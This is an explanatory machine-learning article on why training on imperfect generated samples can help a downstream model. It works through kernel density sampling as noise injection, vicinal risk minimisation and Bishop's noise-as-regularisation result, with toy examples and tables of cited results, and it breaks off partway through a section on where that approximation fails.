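# Why training on imperfect generated samples can improve a model: manifolds, regularisation and added noise

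## What is added to the training set, and why is it surprising that it helps?

Generative data augmentation enlarges a machine-learning training set with artificial examples. Ordinarily, a practitioner collects real examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, such as a microscope image of a blood cell and the name of the cell type. The practitioner then uses them to train a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, or a regressor, which predicts a number. In generative data augmentation, the practitioner first fits a generator to the real examples, which can then produce new examples resembling them, and trains the classifier or regressor on the real and generated examples together. The technique attracts most interest where real data are scarce. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) cites medicine, where cost and privacy limit data collection, and molecular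 simulation, where labelled examples take heavy computation.

The enlarged training set contains n real examples and m generated samples, each with a label. The ratio m/n is called the mixing ratio, and the model trained on this set is called the downstream model. It is tested only on real examples kept out of training.

*Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) describes the enlarged set of n real and m generated examples as a draw from a mixture, with weight n/(n+m) on the true distribution and m/(n+m) on the generator's. The generator depends on the real examples, so replacing one of them shifts the distribution of every generated sample. The classical guarantees of learning theory do not carry over directly, because they assume independent draws from a single distribution.

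Some methods also control how much the generated samples count. If w is their share of the training loss, the downstream model minimises

(1 − w) × (average loss on real examples) + w × (average loss on generated samples).

Simply pooling the real and generated examples makes w equal to m/(n+m). With four generated samples per real example, w is 0.8, so the real examples get only a fifth of the weight in the training loss. Shidani and colleagues replace the average loss over generated samples with its expected value under the generator, as if m were infinite, which leaves w as the only quantity to tune.

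### Risk, overfitting, bias and variance

*Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) uses a toy problem in which each input x lies between −1 and 1 and has a label of +1 or −1. The label is +1 with probability 0.8 if x is positive and 0.2 otherwise. We assume the real inputs are spread evenly over the interval.

The population risk of a rule f is its expected loss on a fresh real example:

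R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)].

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the population risk is the probability of error. The rule "predict +1 when x is above zero" has an error rate of 0.2, and no rule can do better, since the labels are random. If the cut-off is moved from zero to t, the error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on inputs between 0 and t. These make up a share |t|/2 of all inputs, so the risk is 0.2 + 0.3|t|.

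Nobody can compute the population risk without the true distribution. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the empirical risk of a rule chosen in advance equals its population risk on average. This no longer holds when the training algorithm chooses the rule by its score on those same examples. Suppose there are ten training examples, at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9, and two have by chance received the less likely label, +1 at −0.7 and −1 at 0.1. The ideal cut-off at zero gets both wrong, for an empirical risk of 0.2. A cut-off at 0.2 gets only one wrong, so the algorithm chooses it over the ideal one, although its population risk is 0.26. A more flexible rule, which copies the label of the nearest training example, makes no training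 errors and has a population risk of 0.32.

This is overfitting, where the model fits accidental patterns in its training set and therefore does worse on fresh data. The generalisation gap, R(f) − R̂(f), is 0.16 for the cut-off at 0.2 and 0.32 for the nearest-example rule.

Excess risk measures something else, namely how far a model lies above the best that its class F of possible rules can reach:

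excess risk of f = R(f) − (the smallest R(g) over all g in F).

For the cut-off at 0.2, the excess risk is 0.06. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use this definition to show that adding generated samples cannot lower the population risk by more than the excess risk of the model trained on real data alone. In the toy problem, generated samples can therefore reduce the error by at most six percentage points. Some writers use "excess risk" to mean the generalisation gap, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), while Xu and colleagues measure excess risk from the best rule of any kind. Their baseline agrees with the one above because the best cut-off in the toy problem is also the best rule of any kind.

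Bias and variance describe what would happen if one could redraw the training set many times and train afresh on each. For squared error, Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, gives the split for a label T and a prediction Y:

expected error = E(T − E T)² + (E T − E Y)² + E(Y − E Y)².

The first term is noise in the labels, which no model can remove. The second is the squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average label and the average prediction. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one training set to another. In the toy problem, we write the labels as 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, keep the ten inputs fixed, redraw only their labels, and predict at x = 0.5 by averaging the labels of nearby examples.

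| Prediction at x = 0.5 | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the nearest example | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Average of the nearest five labels | 0.16 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.192 |
| Average of all ten labels | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.266 |

Averaging over all ten examples cuts the variance to a tenth but adds bias, because it includes labels from the wrong side of zero. According to *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022), the standard interpretation is that high bias usually means a model is too simple for the task and underfits, while high variance means it is over-sensitive to its particular sample. Regularisation means accepting some bias to limit how far a model fits the accidents of its sample, and averaging is a crude form of it.

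Heskes proves that the 0-1 loss, which accuracy is based on, cannot be split cleanly into a bias that depends only on the central label and prediction and a variance that doesn't depend on the labels. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, can be split this way. Bias and variance therefore explain a gain in accuracy only indirectly, a caution that applies to much of the literature on classifiers.

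### The generators

The simplest generator is the kernel density estimate (KDE), which places a small bump, the kernel, on every training point and averages the bumps into a density. Its one setting is the bandwidth h, the width of the bumps.

The other three are neural networks. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each example into a short code, and a decoder, which turns codes back into examples. Feeding the decoder a random code produces a new sample. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two competing networks, one that produces samples from random noise and one that learns to distinguish them from real examples. In a diffusion model, a fixed process adds Gaussian noise to real examples step by step, and a network is trained to reverse it. Sampling then starts from pure noise and ends with a clean example. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains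 a network to transform noise into data along simple paths.

Usually the generator takes a class as input, such as a type of blood cell, and that class becomes the sample's label. Otherwise, a separate classifier labels the samples after they are generated. Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, did this for a generator that could not take a class as input, and kept only images that the classifier labelled with a probability above 0.8.

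### How a generator can be wrong

A generator fitted to finite data never matches the true distribution exactly, and it can miss in several ways.

A generator's samples may be blurred or malformed. Kua and Song trained four generators under a similar budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The variational autoencoder scored 113.9 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means closer to the real images, and the other three scored 11.0 or less. Wang, Schmedding and Huber give two-headed fish and faceless humans as examples of structural distortion.

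A generator may also leave out whole regions of the data, which the field calls missing modes. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an imaginary generator of cat pictures that produces orange tabbies but leaves out calicos. Or a generator may cover everything in the wrong proportions, as when the same imaginary one produces mostly an exotic breed that is rare in the real data. Experimenters sometimes introduce this error themselves. Kua and Song draw equal numbers from each class, but one of the seven classes in DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, makes up 67 per cent of the real training images. That class's share of the enlarged set falls towards a seventh as the mixing ratio grows.

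A sample may also look like one class but carry the label of another. Finally, a generator may return near-copies of its training points. Alaa and colleagues model this as a mixture in which a share A of the samples is new and the remaining 1 − A are training points plus a little Gaussian noise. Copying is a real danger when the training set is small. *Generation Properties of Stochastic Interpolation under Finite Training Set* (2025) reports an experiment with 50 real handwritten digits, in which adding 50 samples from a generator fitted to those digits helped a classifier less than adding 50 noisy copies of the digits.

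Some of these errors may harm the downstream model more than others. If a generator for the toy problem placed 90 per cent of its inputs to the left of zero but labelled them correctly, the majority label would still change at zero, so training would still find the right cut-off with enough samples. Moderately wrong labels can also be harmless. If only 60 per cent of the samples to the right of zero were labelled +1, instead of 80 per cent, the majority label there and the best cut-off would stay the same. But if that share fell to 40 per cent between 0 and 0.3, the best cut-off for the generated data would move to 0.3, and the population risk would rise to 0.29.

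Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the model class contains the best possible rule, and the generated labels have the right majority at every input, then any distribution of inputs leads to that rule as the number of samples grows without limit. Without the condition on the class, the result can fail. If 60 per cent of real inputs lie to the right of zero and the only rules allowed are "always +1" and "always −1", the better rule is "always +1", with a risk of 0.44. A generator that put 60 per cent of inputs on the left would favour "always −1", which has a risk of 0.56 on the real data. Xu and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of why synthetic data improve models, but it shows only how imperfect samples can be harmless, not how they can do better than the real data alone.

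On images, the evidence about which error does most damage is less direct. Wang, Schmedding and Huber blame the omission of rare cases, such as a car in the sea, more than distortion. A classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images gave the intended label to 98.68 per cent of the images from one GAN, which would be surprising if those images were badly malformed, yet classifiers trained only on generated images lost a good deal of accuracy on real ones. The researchers' explanation is plausible but not settled, because the images had already passed the 0.8 filter, which removes samples that a classifier labels with low confidence, and the classifiers had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

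Quality scores also don't show how much damage generated samples will do. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, found that the usual realism scores did not predict how well a classifier trained on the generated images would perform. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that all current measures of fidelity and diversity are flawed, including those from earlier work by Alaa and colleagues that two of the three co-authored.

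### The case that needs explaining

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, distinguish two kinds of augmentation that the literature often conflates. In open-set augmentation, the generator has been trained on outside data, as when a text-to-image model pretrained on a vast collection of captioned pictures supplies extra training images for a small task. Gains are unsurprising in this case, since the samples can carry over information from the outside collection. In closed-set augmentation, the generator is fitted only to the downstream model's own training set, so its samples contain no new measurements. Why these samples would help is the puzzle, and closed-set augmentation is the main subject here.

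There were good reasons to expect that adding generated images to a training set would not help. When Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier only on the nearly photorealistic images of a leading GAN, its accuracy on real images was 27.9 per cent lower than when they trained it on the original data. Better generators still do not match the distribution of real images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to tell real CIFAR-10 images from the output of a modern diffusion model, and it was right more than 98 per cent of the time. Yet when they added four generated images per real one to BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of eight kinds of blood cell, accuracy rose from 97.83 to 98.56 per cent, which removed about a third of the errors. They also observed that an ordinary classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images extracts largely overlapping features from real and generated images,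 so the differences that reveal an image as generated may matter little for classifying it.

Adding generated images does not always improve a model, so an explanation has to account for the failures as well as the successes. Kua and Song added eight diffusion-model images per real image to CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a vision transformer, a network with few built-in assumptions about images, rose from 85.44 to 93.31 per cent, while that of a stronger convolutional network fell slightly, from 94.85 to 94.74 per cent. Some of the transformer's gain may come from longer training, because they fixed the number of passes through the data, so the larger training set meant more optimisation steps.

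In the toy problem, training on the ten real examples puts the cut-off at 0.2 because one label is misleading. A generator fitted to those examples is affected by the same label and adds errors of its own, so it is not obvious why its samples would ever move the cut-off back towards zero. A precise information-theoretic objection is that the samples can contain no information about the true distribution beyond what was already in the ten examples and the generator's built-in assumptions.

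Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that generated samples work like real examples with added noise, which smooths the downstream model. The second is that real inputs with thousands of coordinates may lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions (the manifold hypothesis), and a generator that captures this surface can place new samples along it. The third is that the extra data acts as a regulariser, adding some bias because it comes from the wrong distribution but reducing variance by more.

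## Why is sampling from a kernel density estimate the same as adding noise?

A sample from a kernel density estimate (KDE) is exactly a real example with random noise added to it. This makes it possible to work out almost completely how the samples affect a downstream model. A KDE is a poor model of photographs, but its samples, like other generated samples, contain no new measurements. Any gain from training on them is therefore a simple, tractable case of the larger question of why imperfect generated samples can improve a model.

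### The equivalence

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training inputs, each with D coordinates, and let K be the kernel, a probability density centred on zero, such as the standard Gaussian. The KDE is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ h^(−D) K((x − xᵢ)/h).

Each term h^(−D) K((x − xᵢ)/h) is a density in its own right, namely the kernel stretched by h and moved to xᵢ. The KDE is therefore a mixture of n bumps with equal weights. To draw from a mixture, one picks a component and then draws from it. Here that means picking a training point uniformly at random, drawing ε from the kernel, and computing

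x′ = x_I + hε,

where I is the index of the chosen point. This is also the recipe for noise injection. With a standard Gaussian kernel, h is the standard deviation of the noise in every coordinate.

The training losses agree for the same reason. Suppose each sample keeps the label of the point it came from. The expected loss of a model f under the KDE is

(1/n) Σ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) h^(−D) K((x − xᵢ)/h) dx,

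and substituting x = xᵢ + hu turns this into

(1/n) Σ ∫ ℓ(f(xᵢ + hu), yᵢ) K(u) du.

The integral is now the average loss over all noisy copies of example i. The argument holds for any loss, any model and any number of examples.

If the real examples stay in the training set and the KDE samples have weight w, the combined loss is the same as for noise injection that leaves each copy unchanged with probability 1 − w. With four KDE samples per real example, w = 4/5, so one copy in five has no noise.

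### The extra variance

If the data points are 0, 1 and 3 and h is 0.5, the KDE has the same mean as the data, 4/3, because the noise averages to zero. The variance of the three points is (0² + 1² + 3²)/3 − (4/3)² = 1.556. The noise is independent of the chosen point, so its variance, h² = 0.25, adds to this, and the KDE has a variance of 1.806. KDE samples are always more spread out than the data. In several dimensions they are also less correlated, because noise that is independent across dimensions raises the variances without changing the covariances.

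Pulling every sample towards the mean corrects this. If x̄ is the mean of the data and s² their variance, the rescaled sample is

x″ = x̄ + (x′ − x̄) / √(1 + h²/s²).

In the example, each sample's distance from the mean is multiplied by √(1.556/1.806) = 0.928. The bumps move to 0.10, 1.02 and 2.88, their width falls from 0.5 to 0.464, and the variance returns to 1.556.

The correction comes from the smoothed bootstrap. In the ordinary bootstrap, a statistician draws new data sets from the original one with replacement, recomputes an estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results to measure the estimate's uncertainty. The smoothed bootstrap adds noise to each redrawn point, so it samples from a KDE. Silverman and Young (1987) asked in *The bootstrap* when the noise makes the answer more accurate, which is close to asking when generated samples improve a model.

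When the quantity being estimated is the average of some function a(x) over the true distribution, smoothing with bandwidth h replaces each a(xᵢ) with its average over the neighbourhood of xᵢ. In one dimension, this changes a(xᵢ) by roughly a multiple of h²a″(xᵢ). If a and a″ are negatively correlated, smoothing tends to lower the high values and raise the low ones. The variance of the estimate then falls in proportion to h², while its squared bias grows only as h⁴, so a small enough amount of noise will reduce the mean squared error.

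It is hard to guess whether the condition holds. For data from a standard normal distribution, Silverman and Young found that a little smoothing without rescaling worsens the estimates of the averages of X² and X⁴, but improves the estimate of the average of X⁴ − cX² whenever c exceeds 6. The gain can be large. When they estimated the standard error of a transformed correlation coefficient in simulations with 14 pairs of correlated normal variables, rescaled smoothing with noise half as large as the spread of the data cut the root mean square error from 0.075 to 0.045. Wang (1995), in *Optimizing the Smoothed Bootstrap*, later made the amount of rescaling a second setting to tune alongside h.

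### Fresh noise and fixed samples

Neural networks learn in small steps, each on a small batch of examples. If the program draws new noise for every batch, each step follows, on average, the gradient of the expected loss under the KDE, so adding noise is the same as sampling from the KDE. The one difference is that most programs go through the training set in turn, perturbing each example equally often, while sampling from a KDE picks examples at random, which changes only how much the results vary around their average. In the three-point example, the mean of 30 random draws has a standard error of 0.25, against 0.09 when the 30 values are ten noisy copies of each point.

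Usually, however, the practitioner draws m samples once and trains on them repeatedly. The average loss over those samples only estimates the expected loss under the KDE, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m for any one model. A flexible model can also fit the noise in each sample, which defeats the smoothing. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analysed networks in which only the last layer is trained. They proved that Gaussian noise acts as a penalty on the size of the weights when the number of noisy copies per example grows without limit. With a finite number of copies, the noise has effects beyond this penalty, and the model size at which test error peaks depends on the number of copies.

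Averaging over the noise therefore requires many extra presentations of the training examples, which Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, name as the method's drawback. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, showed that if the network is smooth, one can bound how far the randomly perturbed loss is from its average. For some models, a formula gives the average over the noise without sampling. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) describes this approach as a way to avoid making ten copies of each example, which would make the training set ten times larger.

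### Labels

For a classifier, the natural choice is a separate KDE for each class. If every class has the same bandwidth and the classes keep their real proportions, sampling from these KDEs is the same as picking a training example at random, adding noise to its input and keeping its label. Drawing equal numbers from each class, as Kua and Song did, also amounts to adding noise, but it gives extra weight to the rare classes.

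A noisy copy keeps the label of the original example, which can be wrong at the copy's new position. In the toy problem, where the more likely label changes at zero, a copy of the example at −0.1 lands to the right of zero 31 per cent of the time when h is 0.2, still labelled −1. Copies that cross in the other direction offset this if examples of the two classes are about equally dense on both sides, but otherwise the noise shifts the boundary.

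In regression, the label is a number, and a KDE fitted to inputs and targets jointly perturbs both. Koistinen and Holmstrom (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, set out both sampling procedures and showed that they lead to the same ideal model under squared loss. Write the perturbed target as yᵢ + hη, where η averages to zero whatever the noise in the input. Then

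E(f(x′) − yᵢ − hη)² = E(f(x′) − yᵢ)² + h² E(η²),

because the cross term averages to zero. The last term does not depend on f, so it cannot change which model is best. If η has a variance of one and h is 0.5, the target noise adds 0.25 to the loss of every model. This holds only for the average over all possible noise, however. In a fixed set of samples, the perturbed targets are simply noisier data, and they make the fitted model more variable. Other losses, such as the absolute error, do not share the property in general.

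### What an unrestricted model learns

Koistinen and Holmstrom also worked out where training on such samples leads if the model can represent any function. Under squared loss, the best prediction at x is the average label of the samples that land there. A sample at x may have come from any of the n training points, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from point i:

P(I = i | x) = K((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σⱼ K((x − xⱼ)/h).

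The average label is therefore

m(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σⱼ K((x − xⱼ)/h).

This is kernel regression, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which statisticians had used since 1964. It predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on nearer points. Suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 3 have labels 2, 4 and 3, and h is 0.5. At x = 1, the weights are proportional to 0.135, 1 and 0.0003, so the prediction is 3.76 instead of the observed 4. As h shrinks, the prediction approaches the label of the nearest example, and as h grows, it approaches the average of all the labels. Keeping the real examples in the training set changes the ideal function only at the training inputs, and a new input almost never equals one of those exactly.

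Two of the ten examples in the toy problem, at −0.7 and 0.1, have misleading labels. A rule that copies the nearest label is wrong on 32 per cent of new inputs. With Gaussian noise of h = 0.2, the labels of neighbouring points outweigh the misleading label at −0.7, so the model predicts +1 only above 0.2 and its error rate is 26 per cent. More noise moves the cut-off closer to zero, to 0.18 at h = 0.5 and 0.16 at h = 1, which lowers the error rate to 25.5 and 24.7 per cent.

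That further gain is partly luck, because the misleading +1 at −0.7 pulls the cut-off in the right direction. If that point had received its more likely label, the same noise would have moved the cut-off to 0.23 at h = 0.5 and to 0.52 at h = 1, where the error rate is almost 36 per cent. So noise reliably helps against an isolated wrong label, but a wide kernel also lets any imbalance in the sample shift the cut-off.

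Koistinen and Holmstrom tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, the networks had to recover a sine curve from points with noisy targets. In the second, they had to separate two overlapping Gaussian classes in four dimensions, where the lowest possible error rate is 11.6 per cent. The networks had 40 and 44 adjustable weights, about as many as the smallest training sets had examples. For the noisy version, they trained each network on 10n artificial examples and chose h by cross-validation, using the likelihood of left-out points under the KDE. They chose h for kernel regression by the same criterion. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions for the curve and 25 for the classes.

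| Task | n | Network, no noise | Network, noisy copies | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve, squared error | 40 | 0.0218 | 0.0104 | 0.0045 |
| Sine curve, squared error | 80 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0025 |
| Two classes, error rate | 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Two classes, error rate | 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| Two classes, error rate | 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |

On the classification task, a network trained on 44 examples with noise had a lower error rate than one trained on four times as many without it. The network also did better than kernel regression, although kernel regression is what an unrestricted model would learn from the same noisy samples. Presumably the limited range of functions a small network can represent suited this problem, so both the network's restrictions and the smoothing helped. On the sine curve, kernel regression did much better than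 the network.

These results probably overstate the benefit of noise, because the networks trained without it had no other protection against overfitting, such as stopping the training early. Koistinen and Holmstrom also say that the success on the sine curve is partly due to a favourable choice of sample size and noise level. In a longer paper, *Using additive noise in back-propagation training* (Holmstrom and Koistinen, 1992), they state that they have not proved that noise always improves generalisation. They did prove that the method is consistent, meaning that under suitable conditions it converges to the right answer as the amount of real data grows without limit. Noise therefore does no lasting harm under those conditions, but this does not guarantee any gain with a finite sample, whether it has 50 examples or 5,000.

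### Choosing the bandwidth

How much noise to add is the same question as how wide to make the bumps, which statisticians have studied for decades. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the standard analysis. The bias of the KDE at a point grows as h² and is largest where the true density is sharply curved, because smoothing lowers peaks and fills valleys. The variance falls as 1/(n h^D), because a wider bump averages over more training points. The mean squared error is therefore roughly

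A h⁴ + B/(n h^D),

where A and B depend on the true density and the kernel. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives a best h proportional to n^(−1/(D+4)) and an error proportional to n^(−4/(D+4)). The shape of the kernel matters much less than its width, so for estimating the density it makes little difference whether the noise is Gaussian or uniform.

The error formula also shows why nobody uses a plain KDE to generate photographs. Halving the mean squared error requires 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten dimensions, and 2⁷⁶⁹ times as much for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 recorded numbers each. The formula holds only for large n, so the last figure should not be taken literally, but a KDE that spreads its noise over all the coordinates clearly cannot learn the distribution of images from any realistic data set.

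The best bandwidth for the downstream model may differ from the best one for estimating the density, because the model does not need the whole density. A classifier built from KDEs goes wrong mainly near the points where the two class densities cross, once each is weighted by how common its class is. Elsewhere, a moderate error in the estimates leaves the decision unchanged. *Bandwidth choice for nonparametric classification* (Hall and Kang, 2005) showed that in one dimension, if the weighted densities cross only once and both curve the same way there, the biases of the two estimates can cancel. The best bandwidth h then shrinks only as n^(−1/9), instead of the usual n^(−1/5). At n = 1,000 these factors are 0.46 and 0.25, so the classifier may need nearly twice as much noise as the density estimate does. With several crossings, or in several dimensions, the two bandwidths usually shrink at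 the same rate.

The best h for estimating a particular quantity can also be smaller than the best h for the density, and Silverman and Young give an example. In Koistinen and Holmstrom's sine experiment with 40 examples, the likelihood criterion gave an average h of 0.15, and a criterion based on prediction error gave 0.28. Kernel regression did better with the larger value, but the network did better with the smaller one. The right amount of noise therefore depends on both the data and the downstream model.

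Hall and Kang found that choosing h by leave-one-out classification error works badly, because too few examples lie near the crossing points to give a stable estimate. They recommend using the smoothed bootstrap, drawing artificial data sets from a preliminary KDE and choosing the h that gives the lowest classification error on them.

### Vicinal risk minimisation

Training on noisy copies is one case of a more general principle, vicinal risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik proposed in the 1990s and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed. The empirical risk is the expected loss under a distribution that puts probability 1/n on each training example and none anywhere else. That is a crude estimate of a continuous distribution, so they replace each spike with a distribution Pᵢ spread over the vicinity of xᵢ and minimise

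R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x).

If every Pᵢ is a Gaussian of width h, this is the expected loss under the KDE. At h = 0 it is the ordinary empirical risk. The vicinities can also have other shapes. For handwritten characters, one can stretch each vicinity in the directions that correspond to small shifts and rotations, so the common practice of training on shifted and rotated copies is another case of the same principle.

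Chapelle and colleagues point out that smoothing the data with a Gaussian is equivalent to smoothing the loss with the same Gaussian instead. For linear regression, this gives the ordinary squared loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. For a linear classifier, the 0-1 loss changes from a step into an S-shaped curve, so an example close to the boundary counts as partly wrong even if it is on the correct side.

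Even a vanishing amount of noise can affect which boundary is best. In the toy problem, every cut-off between 0.1 and 0.3 makes one training error, so training error alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. Adding a tiny amount of noise makes the midpoint, 0.2, the best choice. Chapelle and colleagues cite a proof by Tong and Koller that this holds more generally. If a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, then as the noise shrinks to zero, the best linear boundary becomes the one farthest from the nearest examples. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, is designed to find this same boundary.

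How well the method works depends on the quality of the density estimate and the size of the class of rules. Chapelle and colleagues argue that a poor estimate can still give good results if the class is small, and that a very large class can do well if the estimate is good. This helps to explain how imperfect samples can be useful, though at the time they had no full theory to support the argument. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, later proved bounds that support both parts of it, assuming that the functions involved do not change too steeply. The bounds limit how far the true risk can exceed the vicinal risk, but they do not prove that adding noise works better than training on the real data alone.

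Chapelle and colleagues found modest gains when they trained linear classifiers on small subsets of a breast cancer data set with 30 measurements per case and averaged the error over 100 runs. They minimised the vicinal risk directly instead of drawing samples, so the results don't depend on a finite number of noisy copies. The soft-margin SVM in the table tolerates some training errors and has its own regularisation setting.

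| Method | 10 training examples | 20 training examples | 40 training examples | 80 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Soft-margin SVM | 11.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Vicinal risk, one width | 10.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Vicinal risk, adaptive widths | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

Noise of a single width reduced the error by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with the soft-margin SVM, which is the fair comparison because both methods had a setting tuned by cross-validation. Another regulariser seems able to do much of what noise does for a linear classifier, and nearly as well. Adaptive widths, which give isolated examples wider kernels, helped more, and in that case the gain came from a better density estimate.

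Later methods changed the vicinity further. Mixup, a popular technique for training image classifiers, creates each artificial example by blending two real ones and their labels. Label smoothing leaves the input alone and moves a little of the label's probability to the other classes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples* that it too is a form of vicinal risk minimisation. Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2021) added a learned generator in *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*. They compressed two training images into codes with a variational autoencoder, blended the codes and decoded the result. Their classifiers coped better with corrupted images and gave more reliable probabilities than ones trained with ordinary mixup. *Debiasing Kernel-Based Generative Models* (2025) stays closer to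 the original idea. Its generator produces variations on a given training image, using a sampling step that is essentially a draw from a KDE.

Chapelle and colleagues allow any density estimate in place of the bumps, so training on samples from a GAN or a diffusion model also fits their principle. However, sampling from such a model is not exactly equivalent to adding noise, because a sample need not come from any single training example. It may therefore have no original label to keep, and its distance from the real data no longer depends on a bandwidth the practitioner chose.

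## What does added noise do to the model being trained?

Adding noise to the inputs during training makes the model's output change less when the inputs change. In linear regression, this is exactly equivalent to a standard penalty on the slope, and in other models it is roughly equivalent. Training on samples from a KDE has the same effect, since they are real examples with noise added.

### The exact case: a linear model

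Take a line through the origin, f(x) = bx, and replace each input xᵢ with xᵢ + hε, where ε has mean zero and variance one. The expected squared loss on one example is

E(yᵢ − b(xᵢ + hε))² = (yᵢ − bxᵢ)² + h²b²,

because the cross term averages to zero. Over all n examples, the total is

Σ(yᵢ − bxᵢ)² + n h² b².

This is ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared slope to the ordinary loss. The best slope is

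b = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + n h²).

Suppose ten examples have Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 20. Without noise, the slope is 20/10 = 2. Adding noise with variance h² = 0.25 reduces it to 20/12.5 = 1.6. If the real examples stay in the training set and the noisy copies have weight w, the penalty is multiplied by w. With four copies per real example, w is 0.8 and the slope is 20/12 = 1.67.

A flatter line can be better or worse, depending on how much noise is added. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the labels have random errors with a variance of 4. Over many redraws of the labels, the ordinary slope has an expected squared error of 4/10 = 0.4. The ridge slope has an error of 0.364 at h² = 0.1 and 0.416 at h² = 0.25, and its error is lower than the ordinary slope's when h² is below about 0.22. Whenever the labels contain random errors, a small enough amount of added noise lowers the expected error, because the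 variance falls faster than the squared bias grows.

With several inputs, the penalty is n h² times the sum of the squared slopes and excludes the intercept. Noise multiplies the slope along each principal direction of the data by S/(S + n h²), where S is the sum of squares of the data along that direction. With n h² = 2.5, this factor is 0.8 where S is 10 and only 0.17 where S is 0.5. The noise therefore mainly shrinks the slopes in directions where the data hardly vary, and these slopes are also the hardest to estimate. Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, uses the sum of these factors as the effective number of parameters, which here is 0.97 instead of 2.

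### Bishop's theorem

For nonlinear models, the standard result comes from another paper by the same author, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995). The derivation starts with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the model near x by its slopes and curvatures there:

f(x + hε) ≈ f(x) + h ε·∇f(x) + (h²/2) εᵀ∇²f(x) ε.

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes in each input direction, and ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the squared loss and averaging over the noise gives

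E(f(x + hε) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + h²‖∇f(x)‖² + h²(f(x) − y) Δf(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives in each direction. For Gaussian noise, the terms left out are of order h⁴.

The first new term penalises steepness, as in ridge regression. The second has no lower limit, because where the model predicts too high a value, bending the function more sharply downwards makes the term more negative. Minimising the formula directly could therefore produce a wildly curved function. This problem comes only from cutting the expansion short, since the true noisy loss is an average of squares and can never be negative.

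Bishop shows that the awkward term is negligible at the minimum. With plentiful data there are many labels near each x, and averaging over them replaces f(x) − y with f(x) − m(x), where m(x) is the average label at x. Without noise, the best function is m itself. With a little noise, the best function differs from m by an amount proportional to h². The term then consists of h² multiplied by something proportional to h², so it is no larger than the terms already left out. The individual errors f(x) − y can remain large, since only their average at each x has to be small. What remains is

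average loss + h² × average of ‖∇f(x)‖².

This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, and for a linear model it is ridge regression again.

A similar argument works for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of a class and a = log(p/(1 − p)) is its log-odds, the penalty is the average of (h²/2) p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. So the penalty mainly discourages steep changes in the log-odds where the classifier is unsure, usually near the boundary between classes.

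### Where the approximation fails

The word "equivalent" in the title has been disputed. According to *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023), An argued in 1996 that adding noise is not exactly the same as regularisation. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) calls the regularisation claim invalid, but accepts that input noise may improve generalisation.

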